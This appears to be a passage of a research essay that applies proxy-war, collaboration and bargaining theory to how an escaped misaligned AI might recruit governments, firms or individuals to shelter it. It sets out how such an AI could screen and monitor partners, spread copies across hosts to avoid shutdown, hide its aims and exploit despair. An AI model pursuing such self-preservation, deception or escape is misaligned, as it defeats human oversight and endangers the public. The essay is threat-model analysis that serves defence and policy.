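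But the evidence against Shulman isn't strong. Rubin and Malone's data don't show whether support came before or after the fighting grew, and including sponsorship did improve their model's fit to the data used to build it. Also, no past sponsor could have offered an advantage like the one Shulman describes. If an AI could offer it, the historical record would understate the value of its help.

Of the ways sponsors choose proxies, shared identity transfers least well to an AI. Ethnic kin are, or at least seem to the sponsor, easier to understand and more likely to share its aims. An AI has no ethnic kin, and few people would have reason to see its goals as their own. Its closest equivalent might be other AI systems, like Agent-4's AI ally in the rival state. Such an ally can do for an AI what a sympathetic minority across the border does for a government, if the two AIs have compatible goals.

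### Sponsors that are not states

Moghadam and Wyss argue that armed groups sponsor other armed groups for different reasons than states do. A state already has territory and recognised authority, and mostly wants a proxy to fight so that it can avoid the consequences of fighting openly. A non-state sponsor is usually trying to survive, and may be good at fighting but bad at winning trust outside its own community. It therefore looks for partners with the political standing it lacks, and gives them secondary tasks such as patrols and local government.

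The first of three test cases is al-Qaida in the Arabian Peninsula, which once backed one side of a tribal inheritance dispute in Yemen and insisted that its fighters openly declare their loyalty. The tribes drove it out. When it captured al-Mukalla in 2015, it was more careful. It handed the government buildings to a new council led by tribal elders and religious scholars, and gave the council several million dollars taken from the city's central bank to provide water, electricity and fuel. The council had about 5,000 militiamen, possibly more than al-Qaida had fighters. But al-Qaida never delivered the light weapons it had promised them, and it remained much stronger than the council.

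In northern Syria, the Kurdish People's Protection Units worked with small Arab, Turkmen and Christian militias under a joint name. These militias added little military strength but made it easier for the Kurdish force to advance into areas where people distrusted it. After taking the city of Manbij, the Kurdish force handed control to a mostly Arab and Turkmen council but left military advisers behind.

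The third case, Hezbollah's Lebanese Resistance Brigades, fits less well. Hezbollah opened the brigades to all religions to broaden its appeal in Lebanon, but it used them for some attacks and never treated them as equals. Hezbollah was stronger than many national armies and could easily do without the brigades. Moghadam and Wyss conclude that the more capable and legitimate a non-state sponsor becomes, the more it behaves like a state. They acknowledge that three cases from one region are a small basis for a general theory.

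| | State sponsor | Non-state sponsor | Misaligned AI at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thing it wants | Fighting | Political standing | Shelter, labour and legal standing |
| Its armed strength | Usually much greater than the proxy's | Usually greater than the proxy's | None |
| How it treats the relationship in public | Often denies it | Often advertises it | Probably hides it |
| Which side depends more on the other | The proxy | Closer to equal | The AI |

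A newly escaped AI would have more in common with the non-state sponsors. It would put its own survival first, have no recognised authority, and need people whom others were willing to deal with. If so, it may not look for armed groups first, because a respectable firm or a local council could get it a building permit and a militia could not. The failure in the tribal dispute also suggests that an AI would do badly if it demanded open allegiance, and better if it paid people for things they already wanted to do.

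In all three cases, though, the sponsor was better armed than its proxies, an advantage that an AI without weapons would lack. Moghadam and Wyss expect weak non-state sponsors to have short-lived, businesslike relationships with partners who may sell their services to the highest bidder, and an unarmed AI would be even weaker than those sponsors. Their finding about stronger sponsors suggests that if the AI later acquired factories and robots, it would become more controlling, and partners that had joined as equals might not remain so.

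### How sponsors try to keep control

A sponsor can control its proxy closely or leave it mostly alone. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl (2022), in *Indirect Governance at War*, call close control "delegation" and loose control "orchestration". In delegation, the sponsor trains the fighters, shelters them or puts its own people among them, so it can see what they do and withdraw its help. In orchestration, it only sends money, weapons or information. Earlier research, such as Daniel Byman and Sarah Kreps's 2010 article on state-sponsored terrorism, tended to see loose control as a sign that the sponsor couldn't control the proxy more closely.

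Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl argue that close supervision and loose control both have drawbacks. Rwanda closely supervised a rebel group in Congo, and the group won battles that served Rwanda's aims. But the visible foreign presence brought international criticism, and most local people came to see the group as a tool of occupation. Sudan sent weapons to rebels in South Sudan and could deny involvement, but the rebels also used the weapons against other ethnic groups, which Sudan did not want.

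Their statistical tests cover support for rebels worldwide from 1975 to 2009. Sponsors were more likely to leave a group to act on its own if they shared ethnic ties with it or had several groups to choose from. There was only weak evidence that sponsors kept closer control when fighting a long-term rival. More capable states were also more likely to choose this looser arrangement, which the usual theory did not predict. A powerful sponsor therefore does not always control its proxies closely.

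Secrecy would be an AI's best reason to choose loose control, because it couldn't openly give orders to partners who don't know they serve it. But it would lack the ethnic ties that make loose control safe. How well it could manage without those ties depends on what other tools a sponsor has.

**Screening.** Sponsors send advisers to assess possible proxies, or put rebel leaders through long training to see who is committed. Cuba sent Che Guevara to help the Congolese rebel Laurent Kabila in the 1960s. Guevara advised against supporting Kabila, complaining that he was too fond of drink and women. An AI could read far more about a candidate than any adviser could, and could try out hundreds of people on small paid jobs. But investigators can pose as willing partners, and an AI that knew developers stage fake opportunities to misbehave would have to consider that an eager government official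 or arms dealer might be part of another test. The more common such tests are, the riskier it becomes for a misaligned AI to approach anyone.

Salehyan describes two ways a sponsor can monitor rebels, using terms from research on how legislatures supervise officials. The sponsor can run "police patrols" by placing its own people with the rebels, or rely on "fire alarms", which are reports of bad behaviour from civilians, charities or rival groups. Both give patchy coverage in a war zone. An AI might monitor its proxies much better than a state can, because it could read every message and watch every camera it had access to, in any language and at any hour.

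Better monitoring would also make loyalty cheaper to buy. Let *G* be what a partner gains by cheating, *V* the value of everything it would lose if the AI found out and cut it off, and *q* the chance that the AI finds out. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

*qV* > *G*.

To deter cheating, an AI that catches one cheat in five has to make the relationship worth more than five times what the partner would gain by cheating. If it catches nine in ten, the relationship only has to be worth about 1.1 times that gain, so watching partners closely could let the AI deter them with less than a quarter of the reward. People can avoid being watched by talking in person and keeping sensitive work off networked machines, so the AI's advantage would be largest over partners who do everything online. A government that already keeps secrets from foreign intelligence services would be harder to watch.

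**Payment by result.** A sponsor can't take back a rifle or a suitcase of money, but it can deliver support in instalments and demand results before the next one. Salehyan adds that sponsors may give rebels enough to keep fighting but too little to win, because a victorious group no longer needs them. Knowledge is even harder to take back, because once a state has the design for a better engine, its engineers can copy it whatever happens to the AI. Ongoing help, such as running a factory's software or guiding a network of sensors, gives the AI more control because the AI can stop providing it. A state that dealt with an AI would be safer if it took only things its own people could understand and maintain, though these might be the least impressive things on offer.

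**Punishment.** The calculation above assumed that the AI could cut its partner off. Rwanda could do more than cut off the Congolese rebel leader Laurent Nkunda. It arrested him in 2009 after reports of extensive abuses by his forces. An AI without soldiers can't arrest anybody, but it could withdraw its services, release embarrassing secrets, or make threats like the biological one in Shulman's scenario. If a partner houses the AI's only servers, however, a threat to abandon that partner is hardly credible, and exposing the partner may bring down both of them. In that case, even an AI that monitored its partner well could do little about any cheating it found.

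**Rival proxies.** In the 1970s and 1980s, Syria could choose among several Palestinian armed groups and switched its support when dissatisfied. Groups that compete for one sponsor also have a reason to report each other's misconduct. An AI with enough chips could run several copies of itself to keep up many such relationships at once. But it would need partners who could replace one another, and it might find a hundred people to sign leases but very few states able to defend a data centre. Each extra partner would also increase the risk that someone goes to the police.

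### How proxies turn on their sponsors

According to Moghadam and Wyss, scholars widely agree that proxies may pursue other goals, divert resources, make little effort, switch sides or attack their sponsor. Fear of such blowback helps explain why sponsors avoid very strong groups, but even an obscure group can become dangerous once it has won.

Laurent Kabila was fairly obscure when Rwanda financed and organised his rebellion in the 1990s, three decades after Guevara's warning. The rebellion overthrew the government of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had been arming Rwandan rebels. Kabila then expelled his Rwandan advisers and started arming Rwandan rebels himself.

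The structure of a group also affects its loyalty. In *Fragile Proxies* (2017), Milos Popovic argues that decentralised rebel groups are more likely to turn on their sponsors, because their leaders can't hold everyone to the deal. Henning Tamm argues that a sponsor can hold a group together or split it, depending on whether its resources strengthen the leader or the leader's internal rivals. This matters for governments as well as rebels. An AI that made a deal with a president might find that the army didn't consider itself bound by it, and one that helped a faction of officers might cause a split that ended the arrangement.

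A government may arm a domestic group even when it foresees that the group could later challenge it. *Snakes in the Backyard* (Satpute, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why. In the model, the government knows whether it is strong or weak, but voters don't. A strong government that attacks an opponent with its own forces always wins, but a weak one sometimes loses, and a defeat shows voters that it is weak. If the government sends a proxy instead, the outcome depends on the proxy's ability and funding, and voters learn nothing from it about the government's strength.

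In the most important equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone), strong governments attack directly and weak ones use proxies. Voters therefore infer that a government with a proxy is weak, and if the proxy succeeds and then challenges the government, the proxy will win. The weak government accepts this risk because its own attack would probably fail. The equilibrium arises only if direct attacks are somewhat more burdensome than proxy attacks, but not vastly more, and if a weak government's own attacks are unlikely enough to succeed.

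Satpute sets the total wealth and power at stake to 1. The proxy captures an amount *τ* from the opponent and keeps a share *k* of it. It challenges the government if the cost of doing so, which only the proxy knows, is less than

1 − *kτ*,

the difference between holding everything and keeping its payment. Suppose *τ* is 0.4 and the government thinks the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 1.2. If the proxy keeps half of what it captures, it will challenge with a probability of 60%. If it keeps nine tenths, this falls to 44%, and even a proxy that keeps everything it captures will challenge 40% of the time. Generous payment reduces the risk but can't remove it.

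Satpute's model uses no data and concerns domestic militias and voters. Its logic could still apply to a weak government that used an AI as a proxy against its opponents. The government might know that the AI could turn on it and still prefer that risk to the defeat it expected without help. The AI's cost of challenging the government would also fall as the AI gained robots and took over more of the government's work. In the example, if every possible cost fell by 0.2, the chance of a challenge by a proxy that kept half would rise from 60% to 80%.

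Proxies have their own reasons to distrust a sponsor. Rubin and Malone point out that states often make a group reveal sensitive information about itself, which they can later use to coerce it. Local people may also turn against a group they see as a foreign tool. And the sponsor may lose interest. The Nicaraguan Contras entered peace talks partly because they feared that the United States and Honduras would abandon them as the cold war waned. A group considering help from an AI would face similar dangers. The loss of local support could be especially severe, since the group's neighbours might think it had betrayed humanity.

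### Which side would be the patron

Most of this research assumes that one side is clearly in charge, but real relationships are often less clear. Salehyan distinguishes delegation, where a sponsor shapes a group's aims and methods, from intervention, where it helps people who would have fought anyway. He admits that the two are hard to tell apart in practice and that one can turn into the other. The Arab League created the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in 1964 and at first oversaw its leadership, but the organisation came to act independently under Yasser Arafat.

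Describing local partners as proxies can overstate how much control a sponsor has over them. The Yemeni tribes that worked with al-Qaida had their own disputes to settle, and in many places the cooperation didn't last. Moghadam and Wyss also report that the commander of one Syrian militia, which they count as a Kurdish proxy, denied any partnership. He may have been hiding one, but an outsider who sees a sponsor pay a group can easily overestimate how obedient the group is.

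The objection applies more strongly to an AI's partners. A lagging power that built chip plants with an AI's help might have wanted them all along. The AI would not need to control such a partner while their interests coincided, and investigators looking for orders from the AI might find none. But the AI would have no hold over the partner once their interests diverged.

An AI that traded technology for shelter would be both patron and proxy. Looking at what each side could take away makes it easier to tell which has the upper hand. An AI that hands over designs can't recall them, so in Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl's terms it has only rewards to offer. The government that houses its servers, however, can cut the power. In the first months, the government would therefore look much more like a patron than the AI, even if the AI were far more intelligent and had proposed the deal.

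The closest precedent for that arrangement may be the PLO's stay in Jordan in the 1960s. Jordan hosted and supported Palestinian fighters, who attacked Israel without Jordan's permission, and Israel retaliated on Jordanian soil. The fighters carried weapons openly, set up checkpoints and collected "taxes", until they were in effect running a rival government. After another Palestinian group landed hijacked airliners in the country in September 1970, Jordan broke with the organisations and began driving them out by force.

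Jordan could do this because its army still obeyed it. A government that sheltered an AI might have given the AI access to its own army's communications, targeting and supplies, and might also have come to depend on the AI to run its factories and power stations. The government could then cut the AI's power only by shutting down much of its own economy and defence.

An AI might also try to avoid depending on one host. UNITA received help from the United States, South Africa and other African states, so no single backer could control it by threatening to withdraw support. Rebels can play several patrons against one another to get more resources with fewer conditions. An AI with copies in two or three countries could do the same, and each government would know that shutting down its own copy might give the others an advantage. This would work less well if the governments shared what they knew,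 and it would fail if the copies had to compete with each other and stopped cooperating.

The government's bargaining position would therefore be strongest at the beginning, while it could still disconnect a single AI without much harm to itself. To keep that position, it would have to run its essential services without the AI, keep the AI's hardware in places its own people controlled, and refuse help that it couldn't later do without. It would then give up much of the advantage over its rivals that had made the offer attractive. A government desperate enough to shelter a misaligned AI might find this harder than most governments would.

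## Why a government, firm or faction would accept

A leader who felt fairly safe, not just a desperate one, might accept a misaligned AI's offer if the rewards were large and the harm fell mostly on other people. In *The Dictator's Handbook*, the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) assume that leaders do whatever keeps them in power and look after the national interest only when they have to. Their theory centres on the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader must keep to stay in power. They estimate its size at about 35 million voters for an American president, and at seven or eight people for the ruler of North Korea in 2011.

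A leader with few backers can reward each of them with money or jobs, but one who depends on millions can't afford that and has to win them over with policies they like. This makes giving up such a policy expensive. If a foreign government wants a concession that costs each backer $1,000, a ruler with 500 backers can make up their losses with $500,000, but an elected leader with five million needs $5 billion. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that buying policy from a democracy is "very, very expensive", and that donors therefore give aid to dictators. According to the blog Isegoria, their book's example of a failed purchase is Turkey, which refused to let the United States attack Iraq from its bases because the reward was too small.

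On this theory, an AI that wanted land and power for a server farm would get them most cheaply from a ruler with few backers. Firms can be cheap to win over too, even in a democracy, because many have boards of 12 people or fewer. Smith's favourite example is FIFA, football's governing body, where 12 committee votes could decide who hosted a World Cup with a budget of about $4 billion. The BBC alleged that the going bribe was $800,000 a vote, so a majority would have cost $9.6 million, or about a quarter of 1% of the budget.

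### How well the theory has held up

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *A Political Economy of Aid*, tested the idea on aid given between 1960 and 2001 by members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Relatively poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to get aid. Among recipients, those with larger coalitions got more, which makes sense if their consent costs more. In the model, the leaders of both countries benefit from the deal, while the recipient country's citizens lose.

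Evidence from the United Nations points the other way. Since the mid-1980s, American law has directed officials to consider countries' votes on important General Assembly questions when they allocate aid. Carter and Stone (2014), in *Democracy and Multilateralism*, found that democracies sided with the United States on such questions 41% of the time and other countries 29%, even though democracies seemed to disagree with American positions more. They argue that American promises and threats are more believable when aimed at democracies, because rewarding autocrats is unpopular in Congress and punishing an autocratic ally could lose the United States a partner it needs. Hug and Høyland (2020), in *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General*, repeated the analysis and concluded that some of the main findings probably came from a badly specified model, although their own results were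 preliminary.

Only half of Carter and Stone's explanation applies to an AI. An AI could hardly risk punishing its only host, but it has no Congress to answer to.

The wider theory also has weaker support than its first tests suggested. The effects of coalition size are hard to separate from those of democracy, because countries with large coalitions are usually democracies. A 2003 book by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and two co-authors tried to separate them with a technique that attributed everything the two have in common to coalition size. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, corrected this, and 33 of the 70 results they checked either lost statistical significance or reversed. For instance, larger coalitions were associated with higher government spending before the correction and lower spending after it. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008),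 in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method but said that coalition size still predicted what leaders provide in new tests.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* objects that in many autocracies no working rule settles who picks the next ruler, so it is hard to say who belongs to the winning coalition, let alone count its members. An AI trying to buy a government's consent might therefore pay generals who aren't in the coalition. Selectorate theory still supports the simple point that a deal is easier to make when fewer people have to agree to it, but it is too unreliable to predict which governments would accept.

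An AI could also offer its backers knowledge instead of money. Money has to be divided among them, but designing a vaccine or a cheaper power station takes the AI the same amount of work whether the design benefits 500 people or five million. An AI could therefore satisfy a large coalition much more easily than a human donor could, provided the voters accepted the risk or didn't know about it.

### Why people have served occupiers and empires

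People who helped foreign occupiers often had motives other than payment. In 1968, the historian Stanley Hoffmann divided collaboration in wartime France into "state collaboration", in which officials work with the occupier out of necessity to keep order and the economy going, and "collaborationism", which comes from conviction. According to the online encyclopedia EHNE, some governments that worked with Nazi Germany wanted to keep their independence or win back territory, and Balkan states wanted protection from the Soviet Union. Vichy France hoped to keep its territory whole, and its leaders also used the defeat to remake the state to their liking.

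Fear is best at producing collaborators when an occupier is already in control. *Civilian Collaboration and Reprisals Behind Ukraine's Front Lines* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) reports that residents of occupied Ukraine are more likely to collaborate where Russian forces hold more territory, because their own side is less able to punish them. A newly escaped AI would hold no territory and could not protect anyone who helped it. Unless it had something like the biological weapon in Shulman's scenario, people would have more reason to fear being caught helping it than to fear refusing. Early partners who acted out of fear would mostly be afraid of other people, such as a stronger neighbour or a rival faction.

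If an AI gained a hold over people, their opinions of it would be a poor guide to their actions. Kalyvas, in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, separates support as an attitude from support as an action, and makes no assumption about what people who help an armed group actually prefer. A survey in which almost everyone opposed an AI takeover would therefore be weak evidence of how many would help if someone paid or threatened them.

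Local rivalry is probably the motive with the closest counterpart in the AI case. Kalyvas's book on civil war, quoted in a review by Lancaster, traces violence to a "convergence between local motives and supralocal imperatives". People use the war to settle their own disputes, and armed groups use those people for their own ends. The political scientist Laia Balcells, who studied the Spanish civil war, argues that local elites get an occupier's security forces to remove their political rivals, most eagerly where political competition is close. Similarly, an officer who wanted a colleague's post, or a company that wanted a competitor's customers, could accept an AI's help without caring about its goals. This motive requires neither war nor sympathy for AI, and it is common in ordinary politics and business.

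Fewer people collaborated out of belief. The Israeli think tank JCFA estimates that no more than 2% of the European population supported unconditional collaboration with the Nazis. Germany at first preferred established officials, who could keep a country running, to these enthusiasts. An AI would have the same reason to prefer a manager at an electricity company who doesn't care about its goals to a devoted follower without useful access.

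Some people also collaborated in the hope of limiting the harm. The Polish historian Czesław Madajczyk distinguished "useful" from "harmful" collaboration, though EHNE warns that such boundaries were porous. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, it demanded more weapons, food, workers and soldiers from its partners. Established elites gradually withdrew or became less cooperative, and committed collaborationists replaced them, leaving anyone who had stayed to limit the harm with less influence.

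With an AI, this motive might sound responsible. An official could argue that an escaped AI will find shelter somewhere, so it should be somewhere sensible people can watch it. Even someone who thoroughly distrusted the AI could accept for that reason. The wartime record suggests asking in advance which demands the official would refuse, and whether anyone could still refuse them when they came.

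The British historian Ronald Robinson argued that European empires depended on local collaborators, who helped create, preserve and eventually dissolve them. An AI that still needed human labour would depend on its partners in much the same way, but it might outgrow that dependence, which no empire ever did.

### A lagging power afraid of permanent inferiority

A government that is behind in AI may accept a risky offer because it expects its position to get worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that analysts since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war. AI could shift power very quickly. Some of the writers they discuss worry that a leading state could use it to find a rival's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence, so that the rival's nuclear weapons would no longer deter anyone.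 The rival might then have no chance to catch up.

Others doubt this. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and some expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, a lagging power can safely wait. But its leaders will act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A government could therefore take a desperate gamble to avoid an inferiority that would never have come. An AI seeking shelter would also have good reason to exaggerate the danger.

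A government might also want help with problems at home. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including systems for monitoring dissidents. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* describes several of these cases. A single consultant working for Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile phone operators and compiles dossiers on people. A Chinese intelligence office concerned with religion now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that used to require many teams of analysts.

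Anthropic banned the accounts, but this didn't necessarily stop the work. Mali's government ran its system locally on other models. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Axios that the company had seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards got in their way. These users wanted the service and didn't much mind who supplied it.

However, none of them agreed to work with an AI that had aims of its own. They treated Claude as software. The surveillance cases also involved only Anthropic's ordinary models, not its most powerful ones. A government that can download an obedient model good enough to read its citizens' messages has no reason to shelter a dangerous AI for that purpose. An escaped AI would have to offer something that ordinary models couldn't, such as a way to catch up in weapons or industry, and it would have less to offer as publicly available models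 improved.

### A firm near failure or behind in a race

Economists call it "gambling for resurrection" when a firm close to bankruptcy takes a bad bet because its owners have little left to lose. Suppose a data-centre company will be worth nothing next year unless it accepts a suspicious client. The contract has a 10% chance of making the company worth $1 billion and a 90% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, which the company could never pay for. On average, the owners would gain $100 million, while society as a whole would lose $8.9 billion. If the company were already worth $2 billion, and the contract would leave it worth either $3 billion or nothing at the same odds, its expected value would fall to $300 million and its owners would turn the client down.

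Such a company would probably never learn that its client was an AI. It would only have to avoid asking who was paying, and a firm short of money has a good reason not to ask.

An AI developer that has fallen behind could accept a misaligned AI as a partner without any offer or bargain, because the AI may be the developer's own best model. If tests suggest that something is wrong with the model, withdrawing it could put the company out of business, while releasing it could bring in the money for the next one. The managers would accept the AI by deciding that the evidence against it isn't strong enough. Rendall and colleagues warn that striving to be first could start a race to the bottom on safety.

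The managers' own incentives may make this worse. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith discuss the large bonuses that American banks paid after taxpayers had rescued them. The public was furious, but much of the money went to senior managers and directors, who, unlike the public, could dismiss a bank's chief executive. An AI company's chief executive whose directors want growth has a similar reason to please them first. Directors can also push for caution, and so can employees who refuse to work on a model they think is dangerous.

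### People who want AI to succeed humanity, or to have rights

A few people might help on principle. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI will inevitably succeed humans and that we should prepare for this rather than resist it. Someone can hold that view without wanting to help any particular AI escape from its developer, and many who hold it probably imagine a peaceful, gradual handover. But a person who thinks a future run by AI would be better than one run by people lacks the most basic reason to refuse, which is wanting people to stay in charge.

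People who think AI systems deserve rights are a separate group, though the two groups overlap. They might want to save a model from deletion or from what they see as cruel treatment, but that gives them no reason to help it rule over people, who have rights too. A misaligned AI could get their help mainly by hiding its aims, and would lose that help if they found out. Developers could weaken the motive to help by giving staff and outsiders a way to raise concerns about a model's treatment without breaking the rules. Users who have become attached to a chatbot differ from both groups because their tie to it is personal.

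No good estimate exists of how many people would help an AI on principle. The AI may not need many, because one person in the right job could do more than thousands of sympathisers elsewhere. If one person in 1,000 would help, and 20 people at a company can copy its best model, the chance that at least one of them would help is about 2%. With 200 such people it is 18%. If one person in 100 would help, the chances rise to 18% and 87%. These figures assume that people with access are as likely to help as anyone else, which may well be wrong. A company can still reduce the risk without investigating anybody's beliefs, by giving fewer people access and requiring two of them to approve any copy.

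### The case for refusing

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that leaders care only about staying in power. This makes leaders easy to win over, but it also gives them a strong reason to refuse a misaligned AI's offer, because an AI takeover would end every ruler's power for good. The two political scientists also advise aspiring dictators to pick supporters from a large pool, so that each supporter knows the leader could replace them. A leader could not replace an AI that ran the country's factories, communications and air defences, so a careful dictator would no more accept its support than give the whole army to one ambitious general.

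Buying consent may also cost more than the earlier example suggests, because the AI is asking for a share of control and a dictator's backers have a great deal of it to lose. If each of the 500 backers stood to lose a position worth $10 million, compensating them would cost $5 billion, the same as compensating five million voters who lost $1,000 each. Money might not compensate the backers at all if they expected the AI to be able to take it back later.

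A lagging power might also fare worse at the mercy of an AI than as the weaker rival of another state. Weak states have survived beside strong ones for centuries by trading with them, joining alliances and waiting for the strong ones to decline. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence beyond human control might put itself at the top of the international order, above both the state that built it and that state's rivals. A government that sheltered such a system to escape a stronger state might end up under the AI instead. It would usually have safer options, including ordinary AI models, help from a friendly major power and stealing its rivals' secrets.

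Elected leaders have a further reason to refuse a rogue AI's offer, because rejecting it publicly would be very popular. Carter and Stone found poor democracies more willing than autocracies to take symbolic stands that could cost them aid, probably because voters reward such stands.

Official statements from late 2026 suggest that governments understand the danger. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

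American commitments have been more procedural. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The bluntest American statement came from a company, OpenAI, whose Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

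Statements like these are easy to make, and Kalyvas's distinction between attitudes and actions applies to governments as well as villagers. They also come from countries that are strong in AI and would lose the most if someone else sheltered a rogue system. Still, they make refusal easier. An official who receives an offer from such a system can now cite a public position, and a leader who accepted one could hardly claim that nobody had warned of the danger.

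The case for refusing is therefore strong for most governments, which is a reason to doubt scenarios in which several of them accept quickly. The case is weakest for a leader who expects to lose power soon. A president facing a coup next month gives up little by risking the country's independence in ten years. An insecure leader of a country that is doing fairly well may therefore be more likely to accept than a secure leader of a lagging one.

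### What an agreement among the leading states would change

If fear of permanent inferiority drives a lagging power, the leading states can reduce its motive by changing what happens when it refuses. Suppose its leaders value full independence at 1 and losing control to an AI at 0. Permanent inferiority to a human rival has some value *v* in between, and *p* is the chance that they end up there if they refuse the AI's offer. Refusing is then worth

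(1 − *p*) + *pv*.

Suppose a successful deal with the AI would secure full independence for a government, firm or faction, and a failed one would mean losing control. It should accept only if it thinks the chance of success is higher than the value of its position without the deal, on a scale where losing control is 0 and full independence is 1.

| Agreement among the leading states | *p* | *v* | Chance of success needed to accept |
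|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.3 | 37% |
| They slow down | 40% | 0.3 | 72% |
| They share the benefits of AI | 90% | 0.6 | 64% |
| They do both | 40% | 0.6 | 84% |

The figures are invented, but they show that slowing down and sharing each make a deal with an AI less attractive, and that the leading states could do some good by doing just one of them. The actual chance of success depends on whether anyone could believe the AI's promises.

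An agreement could also make things worse. If the leading states slowed down only relative to each other while cutting everyone else off from advanced chips, a lagging power might become certain that it would end up inferior and expect harsher treatment. With *p* at 100% and *v* at 0.2, it would accept any offer with more than a 20% chance of success.

A state would also gain more by cheating, because it might overtake the leaders if it secretly got an AI's help while they held back. If overtaking them were worth 1.5 times as much to it as independence, the threshold in the second row would fall from 72% to 48%. An agreement to slow down therefore needs a way to detect countries that shelter an AI, and a penalty that outweighs what they could gain.

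Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Disclosure would help a small government find out that a system offering it weapon designs had escaped from a laboratory abroad. The part on beneficial use may do more to reduce a lagging power's motive to accept such an offer, if it means that countries outside the leading group get a real share of the benefits. The leading states could also promise technology or protection to any government that reports an offer, which would give governments more reason to refuse.

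## Whether either side could trust the bargain

A government weighing an AI's offer would have to ask whether the AI would keep its promises once it no longer needed help. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. The problem can arise even if both sides understand the situation perfectly and prefer the deal to a fight.

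In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon tries to explain why two sides would fight a war that destroys things they both want. Goldstein applies his argument to AI and humanity in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Suppose two sides are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the total, from fighting, so both do better with any division that gives each of them between 40% and 60%. They may still fight because they disagree about who would win, which Goldstein thinks is unusually likely with AI because its abilities are hard to measure and it has never fought a war against people. They may also fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal that would benefit both.

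Trust is hardest when power is shifting. Suppose humanity would have an 80% chance of beating a group of AIs this year but only 20% next year. A war would again destroy a fifth of the total, and whoever won this year would keep the rest in both years. Fighting now would be worth 0.64 a year to humanity, or 1.28 over the two years. If humanity waits, the AIs can offer it as little as 0.16 next year, since that is all it could then expect from fighting. Even if the AIs handed over everything this year, humanity would get only 1.16 in total. The AIs could promise more for next year, but nothing would hold them to it.

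Goldstein expects a shift of this kind because AI improves with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and increasingly helps to improve itself. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous. Fearon argued in later work that rational opponents may be able to keep adjusting their bargain while power shifts gradually, but that a jump leaves them no time to adjust. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor rather than wait until Iraq had nuclear weapons.

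Goldstein's argument is about AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. A newly escaped AI would be much weaker, but it would face the same problem with a single government. The government would be stronger at first and the AI might be stronger later, so each side, when most vulnerable, would have to trust the other.

Some bargains themselves shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples include the Golan Heights, where high ground gives its holder a decisive military advantage, and an off switch for AI, since accepting one would weaken the AI. Building factories for an AI is a similar concession. A partner can't secure the AI's lasting goodwill by giving it robots, because the robots would let the AI manage without the partner.

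A deal also needs limits that both sides recognise. Goldstein follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies limit wars at conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline, because everybody can see when somebody crosses one. Software has few such boundaries. A government might forbid its AI partner to touch the air defences but let it schedule repairs, including repairs to radar stations. The two sides could then disagree, even in good faith, about whether the AI had broken the deal.

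### How much trust a partner would need

A partner should accept only if the deal is worth more to it than refusing. Let *v* be the benefit it receives at once, *q* the chance that the AI later keeps its word, *B* the reward it would then get, *L* its loss if the AI betrays it, and *r* the value of refusing. The partner should accept when

*v* + *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L* > *r*,

or, in terms of the trust it needs,

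*q* > (*L* + *r* − *v*) / (*B* + *L*).

The numbers in this table are illustrative, and nobody knows what the real ones would be.

| Situation | *v* | *B* | *L* | *r* | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 2 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A rival would accept if this partner refused | 2 | 10 | 50 | −5 | 0.72 |
| The AI promises 10 more later | 2 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The AI pays 10 more at once | 12 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0.63 |
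| The leader personally has little to lose | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The leader expects a takeover anyway | 2 | 10 | 50 | −50 | No trust needed |

An extra benefit delivered immediately gives a leader more reason to cooperate than an equally large promised one, because the promise is worth something only if the AI keeps it. This supports Shulman's suggestion that the AI would begin by handing over things whose benefits a state could verify immediately. The last row is the most worrying, because a leader who thinks that an AI takeover is inevitable, and would be just as bad for those who refused, loses nothing by joining in. An AI could therefore get help by making people despair, even if it never convinced them that it was honest.

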